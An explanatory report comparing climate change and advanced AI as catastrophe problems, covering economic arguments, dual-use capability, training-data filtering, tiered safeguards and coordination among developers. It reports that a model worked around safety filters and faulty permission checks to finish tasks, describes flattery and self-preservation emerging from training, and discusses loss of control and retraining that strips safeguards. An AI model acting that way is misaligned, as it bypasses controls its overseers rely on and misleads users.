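# How Climate Change and Advanced AI Differ as Catastrophe Problems

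## What are the climate arguments, and what would make them carry over to AI?

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth caused by human emissions of greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide (CO2). Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that can now write, program and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the more capable systems that several companies intend to build. Scientists and officials discuss both as possible causes of a global catastrophe, an event that would kill a large part of humanity or wreck the conditions for civilisation. Both concerns have a long history. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much a change in atmospheric CO2 would warm or cool the planet. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided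 it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Climate change has much older institutions than AI does. Governments agreed a framework convention on it in 1992, and economists have spent decades estimating what it will cost and how much to spend on preventing it. AI has no comparable body of work, so people who want early action against an AI catastrophe often borrow arguments from climate change. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists climate change among the things people have compared AI to, along with fire, contact with aliens, the human brain and nuclear fission. The electricity that AI data centres use also adds to emissions, but that is separate from the harm that AI systems themselves could do.

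### How each danger comes about

Burning coal, oil and gas releases CO2, which spreads through the whole atmosphere. Natural sinks such as oceans and forests absorb part of it, but a large share stays in the air for centuries, so the amount builds up. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, put the level at 280 parts per million before the industrial revolution and just over 390 when he wrote; it has since passed 420. In ice-core records covering the 800,000 years before industrialization, it never rose above 300. The extra CO2 traps heat that would otherwise escape to space, which warms the planet. Warming causes heatwaves, failed harvests and rising seas, and in the extreme case, changes that no human society has experienced.

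Economists class CO2 as a stock pollutant, meaning that its harm depends on the accumulated amount rather than on this year's emissions. If the world stopped burning fossil fuels tomorrow, most of the warming so far would remain, whereas wood smoke clears within days once the fire is out.

The AI chain starts with training. A frontier developer, one of the few organisations that train the most capable AI systems, runs enormous quantities of text, code and other data through a neural network on many thousands of specialised chips. This process adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network does well at its tasks. The trained system has capabilities such as writing software, finding security holes or explaining a laboratory procedure. Developers do not program these abilities in line by line, and they discover some of them only by testing. The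 developer then deploys the system by selling access to it, using it inside the company or publishing its parameters. A system whose parameters are published is called an open-weight model, and anyone can copy, run and alter it.

The chain then splits into two branches. One is misuse, where people use an AI system to cause harm, such as by attacking a power grid or designing a pathogen. The other begins with misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Its worst outcome is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. This branch does not require a public release, since it could happen with a system that runs only on its developer's own machines.

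### Five borrowed arguments

The *tail argument* holds that uncertainty about extreme outcomes can justify large spending on prevention even if those outcomes are unlikely. (The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers rare, extreme outcomes.) Its best-known statement for climate is Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Weitzman listed other dangers to which the reasoning might apply, including biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and AI, which he called "runaway computer systems". He felt that none of them was nearly as critical as climate change, but admitted that this was perhaps little more than raw intuition.

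According to the *precautionary argument*, lack of full proof is no reason to delay action when damage may be irreversible. Governments wrote this into two 1992 agreements, the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development and the United Nations climate convention. Both texts reject uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but neither requires anyone to stop an activity until it is proven safe. Applied to AI, the argument is that nobody can prove a future system will escape control, but by the time proof arrived it might be too late to use it. Unlike the tail argument, this one doesn't require probabilities.

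The *externality argument* is that those who cause a danger bear only part of the harm, so they will produce too much of it unless it is priced or limited. The general idea goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed in 1920 to tax activities that harm third parties. Nicholas Stern made it the centre of the case for climate policy in his 2006 review for the British government, which called climate change the largest market failure the world had seen. For AI, the claim is that a frontier developer collects the revenue from a more capable system, but if the system causes a disaster, the developer's owners can lose at most what they invested, and everyone else bears the rest of the harm.

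In the *budget argument*, staying under a danger level implies a fixed total that can be shared out and counted down. Two teams of climate scientists, one led by Myles Allen and the other by Malte Meinshausen, published the basis for it in *Nature* in 2009. They showed that peak warming depends mainly on humanity's total CO2 emissions and rather little on when they occur, so a temperature target translates into a number of tonnes. Proposals to cap the computing power the world uses to train AI borrow this form.

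The last argument is the *portfolio argument*, which holds that the best response mixes mitigation with adaptation. Mitigation reduces the source of the danger, which means fewer emissions or less dangerous AI development. Adaptation reduces the harm once the danger is present. Sea walls are an example for climate change, and the proposed equivalents for AI include better-defended computer networks and faster vaccine production. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, argued in its 2007 report that neither mitigation nor adaptation could avoid all the damage alone.

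### The mathematics of the tail argument

Later writers rely heavily on Weitzman's formal version of the tail argument. Weitzman asks how much consumption society should give up today to obtain one more certain unit of consumption about two centuries from now. Let today's consumption be 1, and let C be future consumption after subtracting climate damage. The logarithm of C, called Y, then measures growth, and is positive if people end up richer than today and negative if they end up poorer.

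An extra unit is worth more to the poor than to the rich, and the number η (eta), the degree of risk aversion, sets how much more. In the standard model the value of an extra unit is C to the power −η, which equals exp(−ηY). With η at 2, a unit is worth four times as much in a world where consumption has halved, and ten thousand times as much where it has fallen to a hundredth. Nobody knows which world will come about, so the calculation averages over all of them. The sacrifice worth making today is then

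β × E[exp(−ηY)]

where E stands for the average weighted by probability and β is a discount for the passage of time.

If Y follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a known mean μ and a known spread s, the average is exp(−ημ + η²s²/2). This number is finite, and a great deal of economics depends on it. But nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from a limited number of studies of a planet that has never been through this before. The evidence fits both small and large values of s, and averaging the corresponding narrow and wide bell curves gives a Student-t distribution. Its middle looks almost identical to that of a bell curve, but its tails are fat, meaning that probability falls much more slowly as results get more extreme.

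Weitzman shows how much the shape of the tail matters by fitting a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed curve to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. He sets both curves to give even odds of 3°C or more and a 15 percent chance of 4.5°C or more, so no one could tell them apart using evidence near the middle. But the fat-tailed curve gives a 1.4 percent chance of 10°C or more, while the thin-tailed curve gives a chance of about seven in ten million.

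As Y falls towards ruin, the value of an extra unit, exp(−ηY), grows exponentially, while the probability of such a low Y shrinks only as a power of Y. The value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the sum in the formula grows without limit, and so does the sacrifice worth making today. This holds for any finite amount of data. Weitzman named the general form of this result the dismal theorem.

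Weitzman knew that nobody would take an infinite answer at face value, so he put a floor under consumption. The floor depends on a number λ (lambda), the rate at which a society trades consumption against a small chance of its own end. Under the dismal theorem, the sum again grows without limit as λ grows, however much has been learned. With λ at 1,000, η at 2 and a 0.5 percent chance that everyone dies, he calculates that society should give up about 83 percent of its consumption to remove the risk. With λ at 100, which is roughly the figure economists use for a single human life relative to yearly consumption, the answer is 33 percent. Both answers are enormous, and the difference between them comes entirely from λ, which no one knows how to measure.

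William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, thought the problem lay in the assumptions. He objected in a discussion draft that the utility function treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, so a society would pay almost anything to avoid even an infinitesimal chance of it. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the formula, they should pay whether the chance of impact is one in ten billion or one in a number with a million zeros. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention is prohibitively expensive. He suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

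He also showed that fat tails produce the infinity only if they are very fat or risk aversion is very high. Using collapses of output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he roughly estimated how fat the tail of economic disasters is. He found that η, the measure of risk aversion, would need to be at least 4 for the sum to become infinite, which he considered higher than people normally show. He knew that wars and revolutions in single countries are an imperfect guide to a planetary disaster, but they at least provide data from real events.

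Weitzman largely agreed with him. *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman 2013) calls the infinite limit "empirically unbelievable", since no society would pay an unlimited sum to keep one unit of carbon out of the air. He kept the theorem as a warning that an analysis of a possible catastrophe cannot leave out the tail merely because it is hard to estimate.

### When a difference matters

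Climate change and AI differ in dozens of ways, but listing the differences doesn't show that climate arguments fail to carry over to AI. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes the plain form of an argument from analogy. A source case and a target case are alike in some respects, and the source has a further feature, so the target probably has it too. The strength of such an argument doesn't depend simply on the number of likenesses and differences.

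Counting similarities and differences doesn't show whether an argument carries over, because most of them are irrelevant. For example, "same colour as" among swans and "same length as" among line segments follow the same three logical rules (anything matches itself, matching goes both ways, and two things that match a third match each other). Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this that line segments of the same length do too.

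The philosopher Paul Bartha has a better procedure. It starts with the source case alone and spells out how its known features connect to the conclusion. The features on which the conclusion depends are the critical ones, and the next step is to check whether the target lacks any of them. If it does, the argument fails, however similar the two cases are in other ways. Otherwise the conclusion is plausible and deserves investigation, which is all Bartha thinks an analogy can show. An older condition from the philosopher Mary Hesse has much the same effect, since it rules out an analogy when people already know that the target lacks something essential to the source.

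Easwaran, in *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's book of that title, applies the procedure to the old argument for life on Mars. In the eighteenth century Thomas Reid pointed out that Mars, like the Earth, orbits the sun, has moons and turns on its axis, and suggested that it might also be inhabited. The importance of the differences between the planets could not be judged by how large they looked. Liquid water and an atmosphere are essential to life on Earth, so the discovery that Mars lacks them badly weakened the argument, until evidence emerged that Mars had both billions of years ago. Its cold turned out to matter much less than people had supposed, because organisms live inside Antarctic ice. The size of its moons looks trivial but may be critical, because they are too small to raise tides and some scientists think that life on Earth began in tide pools.

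Weitzman applied something close to this test to the tail argument in 2009. The argument depends on ignorance about the worst cases, so he looked at risks where people are less ignorant. The odds of a catastrophic asteroid strike are very small and nearly known, because people can track orbits and study past collisions. With genetically modified crops, there is a general reason to expect limits on the harm, since natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes in the wild and few artificial ones are likely to outcompete the survivors. He found neither kind of reassurance for climate change. He rightly ignored nearly all the other differences between climate change and these two risks.

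Nordhaus adds that the tail argument applies only if spending can make the worst outcomes less likely. If no policy could prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, he points out, how terrible they would be should not affect how much people spend.

Working through the other four in the same manner gives a short set of conditions for each argument.

| Argument | What has to be true of the danger |
|---|---|
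| Tail | The possible harm has no known ceiling, experience cannot settle the odds of the worst cases, and spending can reduce those odds |
| Precautionary | The damage may be irreversible, and proof may come too late to act on |
| Externality | Those who cause the danger carry only part of its cost, and a price or limit can reach them |
| Budget | Harm follows an accumulated total, and somebody can measure what each party adds to it |
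| Portfolio | People can reduce the harm after the danger has arrived, at a cost that bears comparison with prevention |

The budget argument shows how the test works. A budget divides the tonnes that can still be emitted by the tonnes emitted each year to give the years left. If AI moved ten times faster than climate change, the same division would give a tenth of the years. Negotiations would be much harder and might well fail, but the difference in speed would not defeat the argument, which depends only on there being a total to share out and count down.

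Suppose instead that the danger from AI depended only on the single most capable system. Ten developers with equally capable systems would then create no more danger than one. An eleventh with a slightly better system would raise the danger for everybody while adding almost nothing to any world total. The danger would not depend on a total that could be divided into shares. Governments could still impose a limit, but it would work like a speed limit, which applies to each car separately and isn't used up by other drivers. The budget argument would therefore fail even if AI and climate matched in every other respect, including timescale. Whether AI is like this is a question of evidence, and the answer may well fall between the two cases.

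Differences between the two problems can also make a climate argument stronger when applied to AI. If the damage from AI proved harder to undo than warming, the precautionary argument would be stronger for AI than for climate change.

A loose analogy can still be useful. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on the history of nuclear weapons and nuclear power for lessons about AI, a comparison that critics often dismiss by listing differences. She found writers using it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failed policies, and to make ambitious proposals respectable, and the two cases need not match closely for those purposes. She notes that copying a policy outright demands much more. The five climate arguments are closer to copying a policy, because each recommends an action: spending, acting early, taxing, capping, or dividing the effort. If an argument's conditions do not hold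 for AI, it no longer supports its recommendation, though something else might. If they do hold, the argument rests on facts about AI and, strictly speaking, no longer depends on the comparison with climate change.

Each of the next sections covers one difference between climate change and AI, and explains at the end which of the five arguments that difference strengthens, weakens or leaves unchanged. Near the end, the report covers the verdicts of a few authors who have compared the two risks side by side.

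## Is the danger a waste product or part of what the technology is for?

People burn coal, oil and gas to get heat, motion and light. The carbon in these fuels combines with oxygen as it burns and forms CO2, which almost nobody wants. If a household switches from coal power to solar power, its lights work as before, and its only loss is any extra cost. So the world can in principle get rid of the harm and keep the benefit.

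AI only partly fits this pattern. Misuse draws on the same abilities that make AI systems valuable, while nobody wants misalignment. The difference matters most for the externality argument, because putting a price on a danger works best when buyers can switch to something safer.

### The falling price of clean energy

Clean substitutes for fossil fuels have quickly become cheap. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from a new large solar plant fell about 90 percent between 2010 and 2024, from about 42 US cents per kilowatt-hour to 4.3 cents. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so batteries matter too, and the agency found that the cost of large storage batteries fell 93 percent over the same period. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in 2025, down from more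 than $1,000 in 2010.

Carbon intensity, the CO2 emitted per dollar of goods and services, shows how far substitution and efficiency have gone. Since 1990 the world's fossil-fuel emissions have risen by roughly 65 percent, while economic output after inflation has well over doubled, so CO2 per dollar has fallen by at least a third. The International Energy Agency estimates that energy emissions grew 0.8 percent in 2024, while the world economy grew by more than 3 percent.

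Total emissions still rose, and some activities have no cheap substitute yet. Heating limestone to make cement releases CO2 from the stone, so even a solar-powered kiln emits it. But this CO2 is also an unwanted byproduct, and engineers can look for a different recipe without requiring people to give up buildings.

### Misuse draws on the same skills

A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw has to find it and understand how an outsider could trigger it. An attacker has to do the same work, so an AI system that is good at it helps both.

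Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that people with bad intentions know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

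Anthropic uses a helpful task to test for dangerous ability. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise that paired five biologists with experts in using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could make up for scarce expertise, because a shortage of experts also holds back anyone trying to develop a new biological weapon. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic still judged from all its tests, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts a new weapon would need.

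Software leaves a little more room to separate benefit from danger. In another of Anthropic's tests, models had to find flaws in open-source programs and then build the beginnings of an attack. Mythos 5.1 found flaws in 78.7 percent of trials and the company's Opus 5 in 79.4 percent. But Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade, taking control of the program's execution, on 17 targets, while Opus 5 did so on 4. A model can be good at finding flaws and much weaker at exploiting them. But defenders often want the second skill as well, since writing a working attack is one way to learn which of many reported flaws are urgent.

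Governments have already had to deal with this overlap. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline days later, after a US order restricted foreign nationals' access to it. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reported that security experts had warned the restriction could backfire, because defenders and attackers use the same tools.

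### Misalignment is more like a by-product

Customers pay for an AI system that does what they meant, so nobody has a reason to want misalignment. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio traces it to two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals. Developers then train it by trial and error, adjusting the network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Part of the reward depends on human approval, and people often approve of text that tells them what they want to hear, so the training produces a model that flatters them even though nobody intended it.

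He explains self-preservation in a similar way. No developer gives a model the goal of staying in operation, but staying in operation helps with almost any other goal, so a system that is good at finding ways to reach its goals may find this one too.

Some researchers are trying to find a training method that gives the same abilities without the unwanted goals. If they succeeded, users would lose nothing by switching to it, and in that respect misalignment resembles CO2. However, a better engine usually burns less fuel per mile and emits less, whereas Bengio expects misaligned behaviour to become more serious as models become more capable. Buyers also want AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to persist and show initiative, and those qualities make a wrong goal dangerous. A flattering chatbot can do real harm to the person it is talking to, but an agent with access to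 other people's computers can do harm on a much larger scale.

### Leaving hazardous biology out of training

One way to separate the danger from the benefit is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used the full text for one model and versions with weapons-related biology removed for the others.

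The strong filter dropped any training document that contained at least two key terms from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. This removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

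The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original four-option test, so they removed questions that models could answer with such tricks. On the harder format, where the models didn't see the options side by side, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing.

Open-weight models face a further problem because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the material the filter was meant to keep out. That run took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which O'Brien and colleagues note isn't much in absolute terms. They add that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can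 probably run thousands, and they suspect the main obstacle would be collecting good material to retrain on.

The filtered models lost no measurable general ability, but the tests left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with what the filter removed. The results show that a model can lose this knowledge and still do well at history, physics and college biology. The tests didn't measure whether it would still be useful to someone developing a vaccine, and it probably wouldn't be.

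A filtered model can also regain the knowledge through a search engine. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes such passages helped, but no combination of safeguards worked against both retraining and supplied text. The researchers note that someone who can find the passage could also read it without the model. They also think this weakness could be useful, because a company that runs its own model could connect it to a restricted library for trusted users only.

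Filtering training data does less against misalignment. It suits precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. In other experiments, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. It is also unclear whether a much larger model could work out the missing facts from the general biology it still knows.

### Selling one model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic leaves the abilities in the model and controls who can use them, much as pharmacies control who can get morphine. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, are the same model with identical parameters. Anyone can buy access to Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

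For cyber security, a simple detector monitors Fable 5.1's internal activity and flags anything related to hacking. A separate AI model then examines the flagged exchange and helps decide whether to block it. On most of Anthropic's products, blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is why Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and concluded that its release gives attackers nothing new. Defenders also gain almost nothing on those tasks unless they qualify for Mythos 5.1. Only certain US organisations qualified at launch, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

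Anthropic has tried to block fewer legitimate uses by making its safeguards more precise. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, which defenders usually have. It won't look for them in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. The safeguards still block people with harmless reasons to examine compiled programs.

When a safeguard blocks too much, the harm to legitimate users can shrink quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked, because a narrower filter would have taken weeks or months longer to build. By 7 August it had rewritten the filter's rules and cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its own tests. People could again ask about their lab results. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported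 that cybersecurity interventions per session fell by about 60 percent for some users. It also quotes the founder of a company that routes customers' requests to AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Most of that improvement came from no longer blocking harmless questions by mistake. It did not extend to virology, toxicology and molecular design, where a useful request and a dangerous one can be identical. In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Better filters can keep reducing mistaken blocks, but they can't separate identical requests, so Anthropic plans to vet the people who make them.

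Vetting users gives defenders time to prepare, but it has weaknesses. The dangerous abilities are still in the model's parameters, so a thief who copied the parameters would get those abilities too. A vetted user could turn out to be untrustworthy. Anthropic's testing suggests that getting around the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. Vetting also works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, so it can't protect an open-weight release.

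Customer tiers also do not address misalignment, since both products contain the same model. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model had worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs checked. Anthropic says the model did this to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

### Narrow systems

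Another option is to build systems that know only one field. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists this among several ways to limit a dangerous system, along with restricting what it can do and how far ahead it can plan. A program that predicts protein shapes cannot plan to avoid being switched off, so this kind of limit helps against misalignment.

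Limiting an AI system to a narrow field helps much less against misuse if the field itself is dangerous. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, described an experiment with a program they used to design medicines. The program normally penalised toxicity, but for the experiment they made it reward toxicity instead. Within six hours it had proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made any of them, and making them would have been a serious obstacle to misuse, but the program's narrowness did not stop it from proposing them.

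Narrow systems are also a poor substitute for the general systems that frontier developers sell. Customers value a general system because it can both read a contract and fix a database, and separate programs can't easily combine knowledge from several fields.

### The Scientist AI

The closest proposal to a clean substitute is what Bengio and colleagues call a Scientist AI, which would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. To keep its forecasts from influencing events, users could ask it what would happen in an imagined world where the Scientist AI didn't exist. Bengio and colleagues say it could be used to speed up science, help people build more capable AI safely, and check what AI agents propose to do before they do it.

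LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, published a mathematical argument for the system's safety in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the system would learn to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it could learn from human writing without taking on the writers' aims. Training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. According to the argument, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system under stated conditions, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and nothing in the training encourages that. Only building a real system can show whether it would meet those conditions.

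Customers often want AI to take actions, and Bengio and colleagues accept that many tasks require agency, the ability to change the world in pursuit of goals. LawZero's design keeps the predictor separate from the code that takes actions such as searching or using tools. People can inspect that code, and a guardrail withholds answers it rates as too risky. Someone else could connect the same predictor to code without a guardrail, and the combination would be an agent. If the Scientist AI is used to supervise ordinary agents, customers can keep those agents, but safety depends on how well the supervisor catches their mistakes.

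Honesty doesn't prevent misuse either. An honest, accurate answer about how a pathogen spreads is useful to anyone who asks. The guardrail would need a way to determine which answers to withhold, and Anthropic has the same problem with virology.

### Taxing carbon and taxing capability

A carbon tax shows how the externality argument works when buyers have a clean substitute. A coal plant emits roughly a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour of electricity, a gas plant about 0.4 tonnes, and a solar plant almost none while it runs. A tax of $50 per tonne therefore adds about $50 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal, about $20 from gas and almost nothing from solar. The total cost of solar power averaged about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2024. The tax gives buyers a reason to switch, and they get the same electricity.

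A tax on AI capability would have a weaker effect. Axios reports that Anthropic charges $50 for a million tokens of Fable 5.1's output, so a 10 percent tax on AI use would add $5, whether a customer used the tokens to fix a software flaw or exploit it. Customers could reduce their tax by using AI less or choosing a cheaper, less capable model. Either might reduce the danger, but it would also reduce the benefit, and an extra $5 would hardly deter a criminal who expected to steal millions.

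An energy-policy researcher who applied climate lessons to AI in the magazine Resources proposed a "token tax" to raise money for a permanent public fund like those that Alaska and Norway built from oil revenue. One purpose of the fund would be to help people who lose their jobs. That is a reasonable use for a tax, whether or not the tax makes AI safer.

The argument is stronger for misalignment, because a safer substitute would give buyers what they wanted. But nobody can measure a model's misalignment in units that a tax could use, whereas a tax office can calculate the CO2 from a tonne of coal before anyone burns it. Governments can instead pay for the substitute, as Germany did when it guaranteed high prices for solar electricity in the 2000s and helped to create the market in which panels became cheap. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec* reported that Canada is putting C$150 million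 into the Scientist AI and Germany €100 million.

The externality argument is still a good reason to act against misuse, but a uniform tax is a poor tool because the same AI answer can be both useful and dangerous. Rules about who may use which abilities, and who pays when something goes wrong, suit the problem better.

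## Who creates the danger, and how many of them have to stop?

AI looks easier to regulate than climate change in one respect, because only a handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, while nearly everyone alive causes some CO2 emissions. But having few developers helps only if most of the danger goes away when most of them stop. That depends on how likely each of them is to cause a catastrophe, and on whether their failures would have the same cause.

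### Many emitters, few developers

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that the world will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels in 2026, 0.4 percent less than in 2025. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) attributes 32 percent of these emissions to China, 13 percent to the United States, 8 percent to India, 6 percent to the European Union and 2.5 percent to Japan. The rest of the world emits the other 38 percent, which would continue even if all five of those emitters stopped burning fossil fuels.

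The national figures combine the emissions of billions of drivers, households, farmers and factory owners. Far fewer companies extract the fuel. Carbon Majors, a database of fossil-fuel producers, traced 80 percent of fossil CO2 emissions between 2016 and 2022 to 57 companies and state producers. But most of these firms sell much the same fuel, so when one coal company closes a mine, its customers can usually buy from another.

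Perhaps ten companies are building AI at or near the frontier. The newsletter writer Alberto thinks that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate and that the others will struggle to catch up (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A longer list would include Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms, some of which publish open-weight models that trail the leaders.

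Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. To make them, TSMC needs machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government can therefore try to slow a rival's AI programme by putting pressure on very few firms. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, though it has licensed some, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

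Oil has no chokepoints like those in the chip supply chain, since dozens of countries can pump it. The chip chokepoints may not last, though, because restricting China's access to chips gives it a reason to build its own supply chain.

The small numbers also apply only to the developers of frontier systems. Anyone who gets access to one can misuse it, so for misuse the developers are more like the coal companies than the drivers. Unlike coal companies, they can refuse a customer's request, as long as the model runs on their own computers.

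### Sum, weakest link and best shot

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that separate efforts can combine in different ways to produce a public good, which benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. He imagined a round island divided into wedges, where each owner builds the sea wall along his own piece of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch of wall, so the island is only as safe as its least careful owner makes it. Economists call this a *weakest-link* good.

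A *best-shot* good depends only on the most successful effort. If several air-defense batteries fire at one incoming missile, the city is safe as long as one of them hits it. A *sum* good, the ordinary case, depends on the total of all contributions, each counted equally.

Scott Barrett applied the same three categories to international problems in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one successful mission is enough. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the virus could spread back to every other country from the last one that had it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and other countries could stop vaccinating only once the virus was gone. Cutting emissions is close to a sum, because a tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from.

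Each country's emissions add to a global total, so one country's cut helps even when another's increase cancels it. In its 2026 figures, the Global Carbon Project expects China's emissions to fall by 0.9 percent and India's to rise by 4.4 percent. India emits a quarter as much as China, so its increase would slightly more than cancel China's cut. Without that cut, the total would be higher.

### Stopping four developers out of five

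Suppose that five frontier developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent, like separate throws of a die. The chance that a developer gets through safely is 0.95, so the chance that all five do is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or 77.4 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the remaining 22.6 percent. In general, with n developers who each have a chance p, it is

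1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If four of the five stop, the danger falls to 5 percent. That is a cut of 78 percent, close to the 80 percent it would be if the risks simply added up.

Now suppose each developer has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With all five working, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 96.9 percent. If four stop, the chance is still 50 percent, which cuts the risk by only 48 percent.

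| Developers still working | Total risk if each has a 5% chance | Total risk if each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.6% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 75% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the middle column, each developer that stops lowers the total risk by four to five percentage points. In the right-hand column, the first to stop lowers it by three points and the last by fifty. AI therefore resembles a sum when each developer's risk is small and a weakest link when each risk is large. Someone who thinks each company is fairly unlikely to cause disaster should welcome any company that drops out, while someone who thinks each is likely to cause one will care mostly about whether the last one stops.

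The assumption of independence matters as much as the size of the risk. Frontier developers train their systems by similar methods, so their failures might have a shared cause. If there is a 5 percent chance that the standard method reliably produces systems that escape control, and otherwise no danger, then each developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is also 5 percent, because either all of them fail or none does, and four of the five could stop without reducing it. With a shared cause, AI is a weakest-link problem even when the risk is small. In reality, the risks are probably partly independent, since the companies share methods but differ in how carefully they test.

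When a company quits, its staff, customers and chips may end up with the companies that remain. If those are less careful, the danger falls by less than the table shows. Safety research, by contrast, is partly a best-shot problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that once one company publishes a safety technique, others can adopt it. This is plausible, though Dario Amodei has an interest in the claim as chief executive of Anthropic. Every developer still has to use the technique after it is discovered, which is again a weakest-link problem.

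### Free-riding and racing

Suppose a country can avoid emitting a tonne of CO2 for $50, and this prevents $200 of damage around the world. The cut is worth making globally, but if the country suffers 3 percent of the world's climate damage, it gets back only $6 for its $50. It would rather let other countries make the cuts and skip its own, even if all the others had already made theirs. This free-riding is the main reason climate treaties are hard to enforce.

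An AI developer is in a different position, because a catastrophe would also kill or disempower its own owners and staff. A company that had no rivals and believed its next system had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone would have a strong reason to wait. But if it has rivals and they carry on, stopping achieves little. In the right-hand column of the table, a company that stops while four others continue lowers the danger only from 96.9 to 93.8 percent, and it gives up the potential gains from its system. If the other four have already stopped, the last company lowers the danger from 50 percent to zero by stopping too.

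Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if the others will. The players mainly need reliable evidence that the others will cooperate, whereas free-riders need a penalty or a payment. That should make an AI agreement easier to sustain than a climate agreement. Hirshleifer likewise found that people left to themselves are better at providing weakest-link goods, which depend on the smallest contribution, than goods that depend on the total.

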